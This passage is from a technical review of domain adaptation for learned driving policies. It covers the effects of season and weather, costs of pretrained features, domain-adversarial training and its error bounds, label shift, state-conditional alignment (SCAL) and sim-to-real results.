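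Mallak and Maalouf also conclude that changing season and time of day together is especially harmful. Moving from a spring day to a summer night lowered success by 81%, compared with 31% for moving from day to night alone. However, all the night tests take place in summer, so only models trained in another season face both changes at once. The figure for night alone comes from models trained in summer, some of them with pretrained features. The spring-trained model was weaker overall, so the 81% drop may reflect that weakness as much as the combined change.

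The finding that rain reduces performance by only about 7% has a similar weakness. All the rain tests are in cities, so they isolate the effect of rain only for a model trained in a dry city. The study had only one such model, which used BLIP-2 features and three training environments.

### More recordings or more varied ones

Increasing the training data from 5 summer recordings to 14 raised a transformer's average success from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points. The study's summary reports a gain of 11.8 points, but that figure compares the 14 summer recordings with 5 spring recordings, which averaged 45.4%. The other 7 points are the difference between spring and summer with 5 recordings each. Training on one autumn recording gave an average of 51.5%, which is also higher than the average for the five spring recordings.

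The model trained on a snowy winter day with cars averaged 50.9% success over all its tests, slightly below the summer-trained model. It reached an exceptionally high 98% when only one factor changed, but that figure comes from a single test environment, the same kind of winter day with animals instead of cars.

Training in more varied conditions had mixed effects. The next table gives the BLIP-2 model's success rates after training on country roads on summer days, after adding summer nights in the countryside, and after also adding dry summer days in the city.

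| Test environment | Country day | Plus country night | Plus city day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, summer day | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Country, winter snow | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| Country, night with animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| City, dry day | 60.6 | 70.1 | in training |
| City, rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |

Night recordings from the countryside raised daytime success in the city from 60.6% to 70.1%, while lowering success in the original environment by less than two points. The reason for the improvement in the city is not obvious. The recordings also made the model worse at night when animals replaced cars, which resembles negative transfer. Each environment had only 100 test episodes, so differences of a few points may be chance. The improvement in rain after training in the city is larger and easier to understand, because the model had by then been trained on city streets.

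### The cost of better features

The plain transformer took about 17 milliseconds per decision, DINO roughly 40, CLIP 67 and BLIP-2 about 2.4 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 33 metres in 2.4 seconds and about half a metre in DINO's 40 milliseconds. The success rates apparently don't account for this delay, since a car that had to wait for BLIP-2 could make only two or three decisions in a seven-second episode. DINO's average success rate was 4.5 points lower than BLIP-2's, which seems a small loss for a policy that might run in real time.

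Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, traced nearly all the delay to a part of BLIP-2 that runs separately for each patch of the image. The patches contain much of the same information, because the encoder has already mixed details from the whole scene into each one. They therefore computed features for a random half of the patches in every frame and replaced the rest with zeros. Average success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 84.2% to 90.4%. They argue that a policy cannot rely on accidental details that keep disappearing. Skipping half the patches also cut the time per decision from about 2.2 seconds to 1.1, which is still too slow for ordinary traffic.

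Because BLIP-2 links images with language, words can also be used to alter the training data. *Drive Anywhere* replaced the features of trees and dark areas in some training images with features computed from words for other things a car might meet. Average performance in unfamiliar conditions rose by 5.5%, with gains of more than 10% in most city tests. But performance fell on country roads at night, probably because replacing the dark areas removed information the policy needed.

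### Why language-pretrained models still failed in new situations

On a real test track, the *Drive Anywhere* policy steered around pedestrians, roadblocks, cones and chairs in all ten attempts with each, and around a toy house in nine out of ten. It had not encountered any of them in training. A network without pretrained features failed in 46 of the 50 attempts. SimLingo also builds on a model pretrained on images and text, but in Fail2Drive it often hit unfamiliar obstacles and failed at closed roads.

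The best-supported explanation is that pretraining provides features, but a policy must still learn the right actions from driving data. In VISTA, a controller had shown the *Drive Anywhere* policy how to steer around vehicles from many positions, and a chair in the road looked new but required the same manoeuvre. SimLingo had few such examples for a blocked road, and a policy does not learn from captioned photographs how long to wait or how much room to leave. Two of Fail2Drive's results fit this explanation. PlanT 2.0, which does not rely on images, failed in many of the same scenes, and SimLingo did much better where braking was still the right response.

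Other explanations are conjecture. Training on driving may have damaged SimLingo's general features, as Kachaev found in robot models. An encoder trained on photographs may also work less well on CARLA's artificial images than on VISTA's real ones. The tests differ in difficulty too, since following a lane for a few seconds requires far fewer decisions than a Fail2Drive route. Running frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same model on Fail2Drive's paired routes would show how much of the failure comes from damaged features.

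## Adversarial feature alignment and its error bounds

In the VISTA tests, pretrained features helped policies cope with night and snow even though the driving heads had trained only on summer days. A developer who also has footage from the target conditions can use it to adapt the features further, even without labels. When a person drives, the car can record the controls as labels, so a new city or season in the same car is not the hardest case. Dashcam video with no record of the controls lacks these labels, as do real images when the labelled data come from a simulator. Hand-drawn labels, such as the outline of the drivable road, cost too much to collect for every kind of weather.

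Adversarial domain adaptation uses such footage to make source and target features alike. Its theory explains when this should help and why it can fail even when the features match perfectly.

### How domain-adversarial training works

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) presented the standard form of the method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They tested it on images and product reviews, but it suits almost any network trained by gradient descent. In a driving policy, the method keeps the encoder and driving head and adds a domain discriminator, a small network that estimates from the encoder's features whether an image came from the source or target domain.

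Suppose the labelled recordings come from daytime and the unlabelled ones from night. A training step then works as follows:

1. The encoder computes features for some daytime frames and some night-time frames.
2. The head proposes an action for each daytime frame, and the distance from the human driver's action gives the driving loss. The night-time frames have no labels, so they play no part here.
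3. The discriminator estimates the domain of every frame, and its errors give the domain loss.
4. Training adjusts the head to lower the driving loss and the discriminator to lower the domain loss.
5. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the driving loss and raise the domain loss.

Ordinary training would update the encoder to make the discriminator more accurate, so Ganin and colleagues place a gradient reversal layer between the two. In the forward pass, the layer leaves the features unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient, which indicates how each weight affects the loss, by −1. This updates the encoder in the direction that makes the domains harder to tell apart.

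The combined loss is

$$E=L_{\text{drive}}(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

where θ*f*, θ*y* and θ*d* are the weights of the encoder, the head and the discriminator. Training looks for encoder and head weights that make *E* small and discriminator weights that make it large. The trade-off weight λ sets how much matching the domains counts relative to driving well on the source data, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. An earlier version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), puts λ inside the reversal layer.

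In an invented example of λ's effect, one feature tracks the brightness of the road surface, which helps the head find the lane by day but also reveals the domain. If strengthening this feature by one unit lowers the driving loss by 0.3 and the domain loss by 0.5, the combined loss changes by −0.3 + 0.5λ. With λ = 0.2 the change is −0.2, so training strengthens the feature. With λ = 1 the change is +0.2, so training suppresses the feature even though it helps the head find the lane.

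Once training ends, the car needs only the encoder and the head, so the method adds nothing to the time per decision.

Ganin and colleagues illustrate the effect with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label. The target data are the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network separated the source crescents but misclassified some of the rotated points, while the adversarial version classified both sets perfectly. The rotation moves each point without changing its label, so it corresponds to a pure appearance shift.

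### Another meaning of "adversarial"

Adversarial training can also mean training against an opponent that disturbs the car's inputs or actions. *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver et al., 2019) used such an opponent to train a policy for a 1:25 scale model city. The policy controlled two cars, each leading a group of vehicles into a roundabout. The opponent was a second network that received the opposite of the policy's reward. It learned to alter the positions and speeds the policy received, the accelerations the policy commanded, or both.

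In the model city, vehicles took 22.1 seconds on average after training in which the opponent disturbed both inputs and actions, compared with 22.8 seconds after training without disturbances and 25.8 seconds after training with random noise in both. None of these policies crashed. But the policy trained with the opponent disturbing only the inputs accelerated hard and had 10 crashes in 26 trials.

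Training against an opponent needs no footage from the target domain, but its designers must choose which disturbances to allow. It gives the policy practice at recovering from those disturbances, whereas feature alignment addresses differences in what the sensors record. The domain discriminator used for alignment does not change the car's inputs or commands, and it plays no part after training.

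### An upper limit on target error

Ganin and colleagues based their method on a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers tasks with two possible answers, such as whether or not to brake. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\beta$$

Here ε*S* and ε*T* are the shares of source and target frames in which the policy *h* is wrong. The middle term, ½*d*, measures the difference between the domains. It is the largest change, from one domain to the other, in how often any two models of the kind under consideration disagree. The last term, β, is the lowest combined error that a single model of this kind can achieve on the two domains.

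A numerical example illustrates the proof. Suppose a policy is wrong in 2% of daytime frames, and the best joint model is wrong in 1% by day and 1% at night. Whenever the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so they disagree in at most 3% of daytime frames. If the rate of disagreement between any two models changes by at most 10 percentage points between day and night, these two disagree in at most 13% of night-time frames. The joint model is wrong in 1% of night-time frames, so the policy is wrong in at most 14%. This is the sum of the bound's three terms: 2% for source error, 10% for the domain difference and 2% for β.

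Adversarial training aims to reduce the first two terms of the bound. Minimizing the driving loss lowers the source error, and the discriminator estimates how much the domains differ. If the best available discriminator has an error rate *e*, Ganin and colleagues estimate the difference as 2(1 − 2*e*), which is 2 when the discriminator is always right and 0 when it does no better than chance. Strictly, this estimates a simpler measure of difference, based on single models instead of pairs. The estimate requires only the domain of each frame, which the developer always knows.

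Calculating β requires target labels, which the developer lacks. The bound is therefore useful when there is good reason to expect that one model could drive well in both domains.

When the head works from features, however, β depends on the encoder, because it is the error of the best head for the features the encoder produces. An encoder that discards the difference between a clear road and a blocked one may bring the domains closer together, but no head can then be right in both cases.

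The bound also concerns a fixed set of target frames, so it limits open-loop error only and does not cover state drift.

### Perfectly matched features with the wrong actions

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives an example in which matching the features makes a solvable problem impossible. The example is abstract but translates easily into a braking decision.

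Let a single number *x* describe each frame. Source frames are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and braking is right when *x* is above −½. Target frames are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and braking is right when *x* is below 1½. The rule "brake if *x* is between −½ and 1½" is correct in every frame of both domains, so β is zero.

If the encoder now adds 1 to every source value and subtracts 1 from every target value, both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and even the best possible discriminator can do no better than chance. But braking is now the correct action above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Any action at a given value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a policy's two error rates always add up to 100%. A policy with no source error would be wrong in every target frame, and β has risen from 0 to 1.

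The encoder in this example has matched source frames that require braking with target frames that do not. Label shift does not cause this error, since braking is correct half the time in both domains, and the error cannot be detected from unlabelled footage. A real encoder is less likely to invert the labels completely, because it usually starts from pretrained weights and gives similar images similar features. Smaller mismatches of the same kind are more plausible. For example, an encoder might match wet, shiny roads at night with sunlit roads by day.

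Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound that replaces β with the difference between the correct rules in the two domains. This difference is zero if the same features always require the same action. Dusk on a familiar street nearly meets that condition, but Fail2Drive's painted wall does not, because features that matched the wall with an open road would lead the policy to drive on.

### When one domain needs more braking

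Label shift creates a separate problem. Suppose the source recordings come from quiet suburban roads, where braking is correct in 10% of frames, and the target is a crowded city centre, where it is correct in 40%. A policy with no source error brakes in 10% of source frames. If the features match perfectly, every pattern of features is equally common in both domains, so the policy also brakes in 10% of target frames instead of the required 40%.

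Out of 1,000 target frames, 400 require braking and the policy brakes in 100. Even if all 100 of those require braking, the policy misses the other 300, so it is wrong in at least 30% of target frames and fails to brake in at least three-quarters of the frames that require it. If none of the 100 require braking, its error rises to 50%.

While the features stay matched, the error rates in the two domains add up to at least 30%, however the policy is tuned. A policy that braked in 25% of frames would be wrong in at least 15% of frames in each domain. One that braked in 40% could be perfect in the city but would brake needlessly in at least 30% of suburban frames.

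The cause is that a useful feature also helps identify the domain. For example, a feature that is on whenever the car needs to brake might be on in 40% of city frames and 10% of suburban ones. A discriminator that labels a frame "city" when the feature is on and "suburb" when it is off would then average 65% accuracy across the two domains. To bring this down to 50%, the encoder has to blur a feature that the head relies on. Without alignment, a policy that used this feature could have been right in both domains.

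Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

The formula holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. *Y* stands for the right actions and *Z* for the features. *d*ⱼₛ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With braking rates of 10% and 40%, the distance between the labels is about 0.30. If the features match perfectly, the formula gives a combined error of at least 4.6%. This is much weaker than the 30% bound from counting, but the formula also covers features that match only in part. In the example with inverted labels, it gives zero although the true combined error is 100%, so a low value does not show that the error is low.

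To check the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained Ganin's method to transfer between three collections of digit images that differ in how common each digit is. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten training iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits the theory, although the experiment does not rule out other causes of the decline. A developer without target labels could not tell when to stop training.

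*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) goes further and calls invariant features "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. It instead matches features among examples with the same label, after reweighting the source examples so that each label is as common as in the target. In the braking example, each suburban frame where braking is right would get a weight of 4 and every other suburban frame a weight of 2/3, which brings the source mixture to 40% braking. The correct weights depend on how often braking is right in the target, which a developer has to estimate from the policy's own predictions. The estimate may be poor if the policy does not yet work in the target. A related idea is to align only frames in which the car is in a similar state, such as turning at the same speed.

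Matching can also do harm when one domain contains scenes that the other lacks. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that full invariance is too strict a requirement when the domains overlap only partly, and gives examples in which training on source data alone works better. For instance, the source recordings might include motorways and town streets while the target footage shows only town streets. The discriminator could recognise every motorway frame as source data, so training would push the encoder to give motorway frames features similar to those of street frames. Training without alignment would not push the encoder to lose this distinction.

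### Tests on road images

Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner (2017), in *Addressing Appearance Change in Outdoor Robotics with Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, tested the method on images from repeated drives through Oxford. Most of their experiments used a stand-in task, recognising which of 20 places an image shows. They then tested free-space segmentation, which marks the pixels where a car could drive. The table gives percentage scores on the target images. The last column is for networks trained with labels from the target conditions.

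| Task and change | No adaptation | Adversarial adaptation | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, overcast to sunny | 68.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Places, day to night | 26.8 | 30.2 | 90.4 |
| Free space, midday to early evening | 75.1 | 85.3 | 93.9 |

Adaptation closed about 70% of the gap between overcast and sunny images, but only about 5% of the gap between day and night. The night-time gain of 3.4 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. Label shift is an unlikely explanation, since both domains covered the same 20 places. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that when the images differ so much, matching the features can remove information the task needs.

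The results also depended heavily on the settings. With plain gradient reversal, accuracy on sunny images ranged from 55% to 76% as λ changed, so some values gave lower accuracy than no adaptation. The team got better results with an encoder loss that directly rewards making the discriminator choose the wrong domain. This gives a stronger training signal when the discriminator is nearly always right. It also helped to start from ImageNet weights and train on the labelled task alone for 15 epochs before adding the discriminator. Without the pretrained weights, accuracy was only 53%.

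Wulfmeier and colleagues compared these settings by their accuracy on labelled target images. A developer with no target labels would have to choose settings another way, so the 82% is probably optimistic for real use.

*Incremental Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Continually Changing Environments* (2017) proposed adapting in stages because small changes in light were much easier to adapt to than large ones. It tried this for marking drivable ground under changing street lighting. Its example images show cleaner obstacle boundaries with staged adaptation than with one-step adaptation, but this improvement was smaller than the one from no adaptation to one-step adaptation.

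### Tests that let the policy move

Better recognition of places or free space does not necessarily improve driving. In *Sim-Real Joint Reinforcement Transfer for 3D Indoor Navigation*, Zhu, Zhu and Yang (2019) measured the effect on a moving agent, though indoors. They used reinforcement learning in artificial houses to train the agent to find a named type of room, such as a kitchen, then tested it in virtual houses built from photographs of real ones.

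Zhu and colleagues kept the original encoder and policy fixed and trained a second encoder for real images, using 10,000 unlabelled images from each domain. They added a penalty to keep the second encoder's features for artificial images close to the original encoder's. The penalty guards against the kind of mismatch in Zhao and colleagues' example, where features align but their meaning changes. The table gives success rates over 180 attempts in 18 unfamiliar houses.

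| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Artificial houses only | 24.1 |
| Real houses only | 32.7 |
| Artificial houses, then further training in real ones | 36.8 |
| Artificial houses with feature alignment | 56.3 |
| The same without the extra penalty | 48.5 |

Alignment more than doubled the success rate, although further training in the real houses had access to rewards as well as images. One likely reason is that the team had only 61 real houses for training, so a policy could easily overfit to them. A second step, which trained the aligned policy in the real houses while keeping its actions close to those of the original, raised the rate only to 58.5%, within the variation between runs. With a simpler learning algorithm, alignment raised success from 16.0% to 34.8%, and this second step raised it to 50.0%. In that case, therefore, the policy itself also needed adapting, plausibly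 because the real houses had more rooms and more complicated layouts.

This is good evidence that aligned features can improve closed-loop behaviour, but the experiment involved no physical robot, and the agent could only turn left, turn right or move forward. In *A Data-Efficient Framework for Training and Sim-to-Real Transfer of Navigation Policies* (2018), a real robot navigated with an adversarially adapted encoder. The transfer also used a few human demonstrations from the real environment, so the result cannot be attributed to alignment alone.

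The clearest early outdoor result came from changing the images instead of the features. In *Domain Adaptation Using Adversarial Learning for Autonomous Navigation*, Yoo, Noh and colleagues (2017) trained a small robot car on simulator images that a network had redrawn to look real. Without this step, the car needed more than five human interventions per run on each of three courses. With the best version, it needed none on two courses and an average of 0.6 on the third.

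In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, a more recent paper on small robots, Díez and Aznar (2026) also tried to align features without a discriminator. They trained separate encoders for simulated and real corridors. Both encoders feed a shared decoder, a network that reconstructs an image from its features. Sharing the decoder pushes the encoders to represent scenes in the same way. A small head then chooses between moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping.

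On real images, a network trained only in simulation chose the correct command 32.9% of the time. The shared decoder raised this to 47.1%, and adding altered copies of the real images to the training data raised it to 90.9%, so most of the gain came from more varied images. A network trained only on real images scored 72.6%, but it beat the full method by 12 and 23 percentage points on two sets of artificially altered test images. On one of those sets, the full method chose the correct type of action only 61% of the time, even though its features formed the most distinct clusters of any network compared.

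### From adversarial segmentation to self-training

Semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, pavement or person, became a major use of adversarial adaptation. Drawing the labels by hand is slow, while a simulator or video game can supply them automatically. Later methods applied the discriminator to the network's predicted label maps as well as its features, since streets are laid out similarly in both domains even when their textures differ.

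By the early 2020s, self-training had overtaken these methods on the standard tests. In self-training, one copy of the network, the teacher, labels street photographs from the target domain, and another copy, the student, trains on those labels together with the correct labels from the source. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, which keeps its labels from changing abruptly. An image's labels count for more in training when the teacher is confident about more of the image.

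DAFormer, which Lukas Hoyer, Dengxin Dai and Luc Van Gool presented in 2022, combined self-training with a transformer network and showed the student network more images of rare classes. It was trained on scenes from Grand Theft Auto V and tested on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs from mostly German cities. The average overlap between predicted and true areas was 68.3%, 10.8 points above the previous best. Part of that gain came from the newer network, so it does not measure the advantage of self-training alone.

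Self-training avoids the problem with braking rates because it does not require the two domains to have the same mixture of features. A teacher that recognises when to brake in the city can label 40% of the frames there as braking, even if the rate in the source domain was 10%. But self-training provides no more information about β than the discriminator does. If the teacher confidently labels a snow-covered pavement as road, the student learns the same mistake, and more unlabelled photographs of snowy pavements may only reinforce it.

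Whether better segmentation makes driving safer is largely an open question. Wulfmeier and colleagues intended their free-space maps for motion planning but did not drive a car with them, and DAFormer was tested on still images. Like the simple offline errors that Aich and colleagues examined, average overlap may be a poor guide to safety. A pedestrian 50 metres away may fill only a thousandth of the image, so missing them would barely change the score.

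*Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (Khurram, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tests adaptation to bad weather in closed loop without aligning features. The policy takes its recent experience as an additional input, and its weights stay fixed. The paper reports safer and more comfortable driving in CARLA than with comparable methods.

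## Alignment conditioned on the vehicle's state

Domain-adversarial training compares all the source features with all the target features, so it can suppress useful information when one domain calls for more braking or turning than the other. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (SCAL; Liu and Cao, 2025) proposes comparing features only at the same vehicle state. SCAL assumes that a developer can drive freely in the source domain and have an expert label the actions. From the target domain, it needs only a small set of images without expert labels, each with a record of the car's state. The policy does not drive in the target domain during training.

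### Matching a bend with a bend

In Liu and Cao's experiments, the state *x* consists of five numbers: the car's distance from the centre line, its angle to the track, and the track's curvature at three points ahead. If *l* stands for the features, an encoder aligns the two domains when

$$p_s(l\mid x)=p_t(l\mid x)\quad\text{for every state }x$$

A left-hand bend approached from half a metre off centre should therefore produce the same features in both domains, even if bends are more common in one of them.

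Conditioning on the state addresses the earlier example, in which suburban and city braking rates differed and ordinary alignment had to blur the feature that signals braking. If the state includes whether the car needs to brake, the feature is on in both domains among frames that need braking. It therefore gives the discriminator no further information about the domain, and the encoder can keep it.

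*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* proves that if the two domains' features match perfectly among frames with the same correct action, their error rates add up to at most twice the source error rate for the worst-handled action. A policy that errs in no more than 2% of the source frames that need braking, and no more than 2% of the others, therefore has a combined error of at most 4%. With ordinary alignment, the combined error in this example was at least 30%. The paper also shows that its lower bound still applies if the discriminator receives the policy's predicted actions alongside the features. SCAL avoids this bound because it uses recorded states instead of predictions.

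The protection is only partial, because it depends on the state containing everything that determines the right action. Five numbers are enough for a car alone on a track, but on a city street, two frames with the same five numbers may differ in whether a pedestrian is crossing. If pedestrians are more common in the target domain, label shift still occurs within each state. A developer could add nearby road users to the state, but would then need their positions in every target image, and few frames would share a state.

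An expert without memory would make a useful comparison for SCAL. If the target states are known, it could label single frames from them, at least approximately, much as Pomerleau calculated steering for his shifted images, and this might be simpler than alignment. Liu and Cao explain that their own expert doesn't suit this approach because its action also depends on earlier states, and the target images need not come from a continuous drive.

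### The algorithm

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a smooth density to the states in each dataset. These two estimates, *p̂ₛ* and *p̂ₜ*, give how common each state is and stay fixed from then on.
2. Train a discriminator on pairs of features and states to estimate the probability *Q* that a pair came from the source domain.
3. Let the policy drive in the source domain while the expert labels the states it reaches, as in DAgger, and add these frames to the source data.
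4. On a batch of source frames, compute the imitation loss and the alignment loss.
5. Update the encoder and the driving head to lower the imitation loss plus λ times the alignment loss, then return to step 2.

The alignment loss is the average over source frames of

$$\log\left(\frac{Q(l,x)}{1-Q(l,x)}\cdot\frac{\hat p_t(x)}{\hat p_s(x)}\right)$$

Suppose one kind of bend makes up 2% of source frames and 8% of target frames, and its features match perfectly across the two domains. With equal numbers of frames from each domain, a fifth of these bends come from the source, so the best discriminator gives *Q* = 0.2. The first fraction is 0.25 and the density weight is 4, so their product is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The bend therefore adds nothing to the loss, even though it is four times as common in the target.

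However, the density weights do not directly affect the policy update. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the term containing the densities does not depend on the encoder. That term corrects the loss estimate but does not change the encoder's gradient. The alignment is conditional because the discriminator receives the state. The discriminator can already use differences in how often states occur in each domain, so the encoder can lower the loss only by removing differences between the domains that remain at a given state.

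The policy update also computes the alignment loss only on source frames, so until the discriminator trains again, it does not account for how changing the encoder alters the target features. Liu and Cao warn that the method is very sensitive to the learning rates of the policy and the discriminator, which varied widely between their experiments. As with ordinary adversarial training, a developer has no target labels for tuning these rates.

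### The theorem and its constant

Liu and Cao prove the following bound on the target loss:

$$J_t\le J_s+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(L+\sigma)}$$

*Jₛ* and *Jₜ* are the policy's imitation losses in the source and target domains. Each is an average over the states the policy itself reaches, so this bound covers state drift, unlike the bound behind Ganin and colleagues' method. α is the largest possible loss on a single frame, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

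Here the alignment loss *L* is the true average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between source and target features at the same state. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The constant σ is the same kind of divergence between the raw images.

The proof bounds the difference between the two losses by how much the pairs of image and expert action differ between domains. An established inequality bounds this difference using the square root of a KL divergence, which splits into two parts. The first, σ, is the difference between the images at a given state. The second is the difference between the car's paths, which arises because different features can lead to different actions. Each step adds at most the divergence between the features at that step, and over the whole drive these add up to at most *L* times γ/(1 − γ).

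Training the encoder does not reduce σ, because σ compares the images before encoding. The theorem is therefore informative only if σ is already small. No policy's loss can exceed α, so the bound is useful only if its right-hand side is below α. With γ = 0.99, *L* + σ must be less than about 0.005, even if the source loss is zero.

A single pixel can exceed that limit. Suppose camera noise gives a pixel's brightness a standard deviation of 2 levels, and the pixel is on average 2 levels brighter in the target domain. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the KL divergence is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance, or 4/8 = 0.5, which is about 100 times the limit. With 10,000 such pixels and independent noise, σ is 5,000.

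Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that σ is infinite when each set of images occupies only a thin surface in the space of all possible images and the surfaces do not line up, however close together they are. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) argues, however, that sensor noise makes it hard to call any natural image strictly impossible. So σ is probably finite but enormous for real cameras, and may well be infinite for noiseless simulator images.

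Liu and Cao acknowledge that the domains must be "meaningfully similar" for the bound to be reasonably tight. In an appendix they argue that normalising the images can keep σ small, but they assume that an image is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, which describes camera images poorly. Applying the same reversible rescaling to both domains leaves the KL divergence unchanged. Normalising each domain separately can remove a difference in brightness, but not a difference in content, such as a wall in the background of one domain and trees in the other.

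Part of the problem is that the theorem's final formula multiplies both *L* and σ by γ/(1 − γ), whereas the proof multiplies only *L* by it. When γ = 0.99, the extra factor makes σ count 99 times as much. Without it, σ could be as large as 0.5, which is still only the one pixel in the example.

A better repair is to use features instead of images throughout the proof, since the policy acts only on features. The same steps then give

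$$J_t\le J_s+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2L}{1-\gamma}}$$

with no σ. This version agrees with a separate result of Liu and Cao's, that perfectly aligned features give equal losses in the two domains. It still requires *L* to be below 0.005 when γ = 0.99, so it supports reducing the alignment loss but is unlikely to guarantee good driving in practice.

Measuring *L* is also difficult. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that discriminator-based estimates often become severely inaccurate once the KL divergence exceeds about 20. At that point, a discriminator can separate the two sets almost perfectly even when its estimate of their density ratio is poor. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) cites formal results that the number of samples needed for a confident bound grows exponentially with the divergence.

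An inaccurate divergence estimate can still be useful for training. In *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018), experiments on artificial data with a known divergence gave inaccurate estimates at every data size tested, but minimising the estimate still reduced the true divergence for data with 1 and 10 dimensions. SCAL's features have several hundred dimensions, so this is only weak support for the method.

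### Three experiments on a simulated racetrack

Liu and Cao tested SCAL in BARC-CARLA, a driving simulator based on CARLA. The source and target domains had the same track geometry and vehicle dynamics but looked different, so the experiments isolate an appearance shift.

The first experiment tested whether the alignment loss predicts driving performance. Liu and Cao trained 20 policies, each in a different source domain, until their source losses were close to zero. The expert was a PID controller, which steers according to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Liu and Cao estimated each policy's alignment loss and then, without further training, had the policy drive in the target domain. They report that the estimate correlated strongly with both the imitation loss and the distance driven, but they give no coefficient.

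This is useful evidence that the estimate can rank policies, even if its absolute value is wrong. It does not show that lowering the alignment loss makes a given policy drive better. Some of the 20 source domains presumably resembled the target more closely than others, and a close resemblance could produce both a low alignment loss and good driving. Comparing policies from the same source domain whose alignment losses differ would separate the two explanations.

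In the second experiment, Liu and Cao varied the amount of target data between 128 and 2,048 samples. They drew the samples from the whole track, mostly from near the starting point, or mostly from near the middle of the lap. They ran five trials for each dataset and recorded the greatest distance the policy drove in the target domain. For comparison, they trained a policy with DAgger in the target domain, where it could drive and receive expert labels.

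SCAL drove at least as far as the DAgger policy with all three kinds of target data, and its performance remained strong and stable with 256 samples, which a camera recording ten frames a second would collect in under half a minute. Liu and Cao describe DAgger as an upper limit on the sample efficiency of methods that do not drive in the target domain, but SCAL sometimes outperformed it. This is probably because SCAL also had as much labelled driving as it needed in the source domain, on a track of the same shape, while DAgger apparently learned only from target data. A stronger comparison would be a policy trained in the source domain and then trained with DAgger in the target domain. Comparing SCAL with ordinary adversarial alignment on the same 256 images would show how much the state information contributes.

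The greatest distance is also an optimistic measure because it records a policy's best performance, which a developer could identify only by driving in the target domain.

In the third experiment, the target images were recorded while a PID controller drove slowly and cautiously, but the policy had to learn fast driving from a racing controller in the source domain. This transfer is plausible because a bend looks much the same at any speed from the same position and angle. The five-number state leaves out speed, so the discriminator can compare a slow frame with a fast one. However, a racing car may take lines through a bend that the slow car never took, and there are no target images from those positions to compare. Liu and Cao report accurate imitation and stable high-speed driving, but only as a demonstration, without success rates or a comparison method.

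Leaving speed out of the state also weakens the link between the theorem and the experiments. The theorem assumes that the state and action together determine the next state, but a car's next position depends on its speed.

### Different grip, layouts and traffic

The track's shape and the car's dynamics never changed, so the experiments do not test transfer to a new road layout or a slippery surface. They also do not test traffic or real cameras. The simulator supplied the exact state, but a real car has to estimate its position and the curvature ahead, and errors in these estimates would cause the method to match the wrong frames.

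Related work on robot arms provides some evidence from real cameras. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, aligned simulated and real images while taking the robot's pose into account. Their method matches simulated frames to real ones so that the overall differences in features and poses are as small as possible. It can leave simulated frames unmatched if the real data contain nothing similar, which would also help when racing lines are missing from slow target data. The method raised real-world success rates by up to 30%, including in scenarios that appeared only in the simulated training data. Unlike SCAL, it needs some real demonstrations, and it also assumes that the main difference between the domains is visual.

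A change in dynamics is harder to handle. Features that depended only on SCAL's five-number state would be identical on ice and on dry tarmac, so the policy would take an icy bend at its dry-road speed.

*BIFROST* (Deng and Hanna, 2026) instead aligns sequences of images and actions that lead to similar rewards and similar later states. It obtains matched pairs of sequences by recording actions in the target domain and replaying them in the simulator from the same starting configuration. Deng and Hanna compared it with a method that adapts to visual and physical differences separately. In a simulated maze viewed from above, where the main difference was visual, the two methods' success rates were 68% and 67%. With a robot's forward-facing camera and a larger difference in dynamics, the rates were 50% and 34%. A real arm pushing a block succeeded in 50% of attempts with BIFROST and 42% with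 the other method, a difference within the variation between runs.

Pairing by time can also cause harm when a small physical difference changes the outcome. In an example from Deng and Hanna, a real gripper closes on an object while the simulated one slips, yet training still pushes the features of the two sequences together. The same would happen if a car stayed on the road through a bend in the simulator but slid off the real road under the same commands.

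## From simulated images to real cameras

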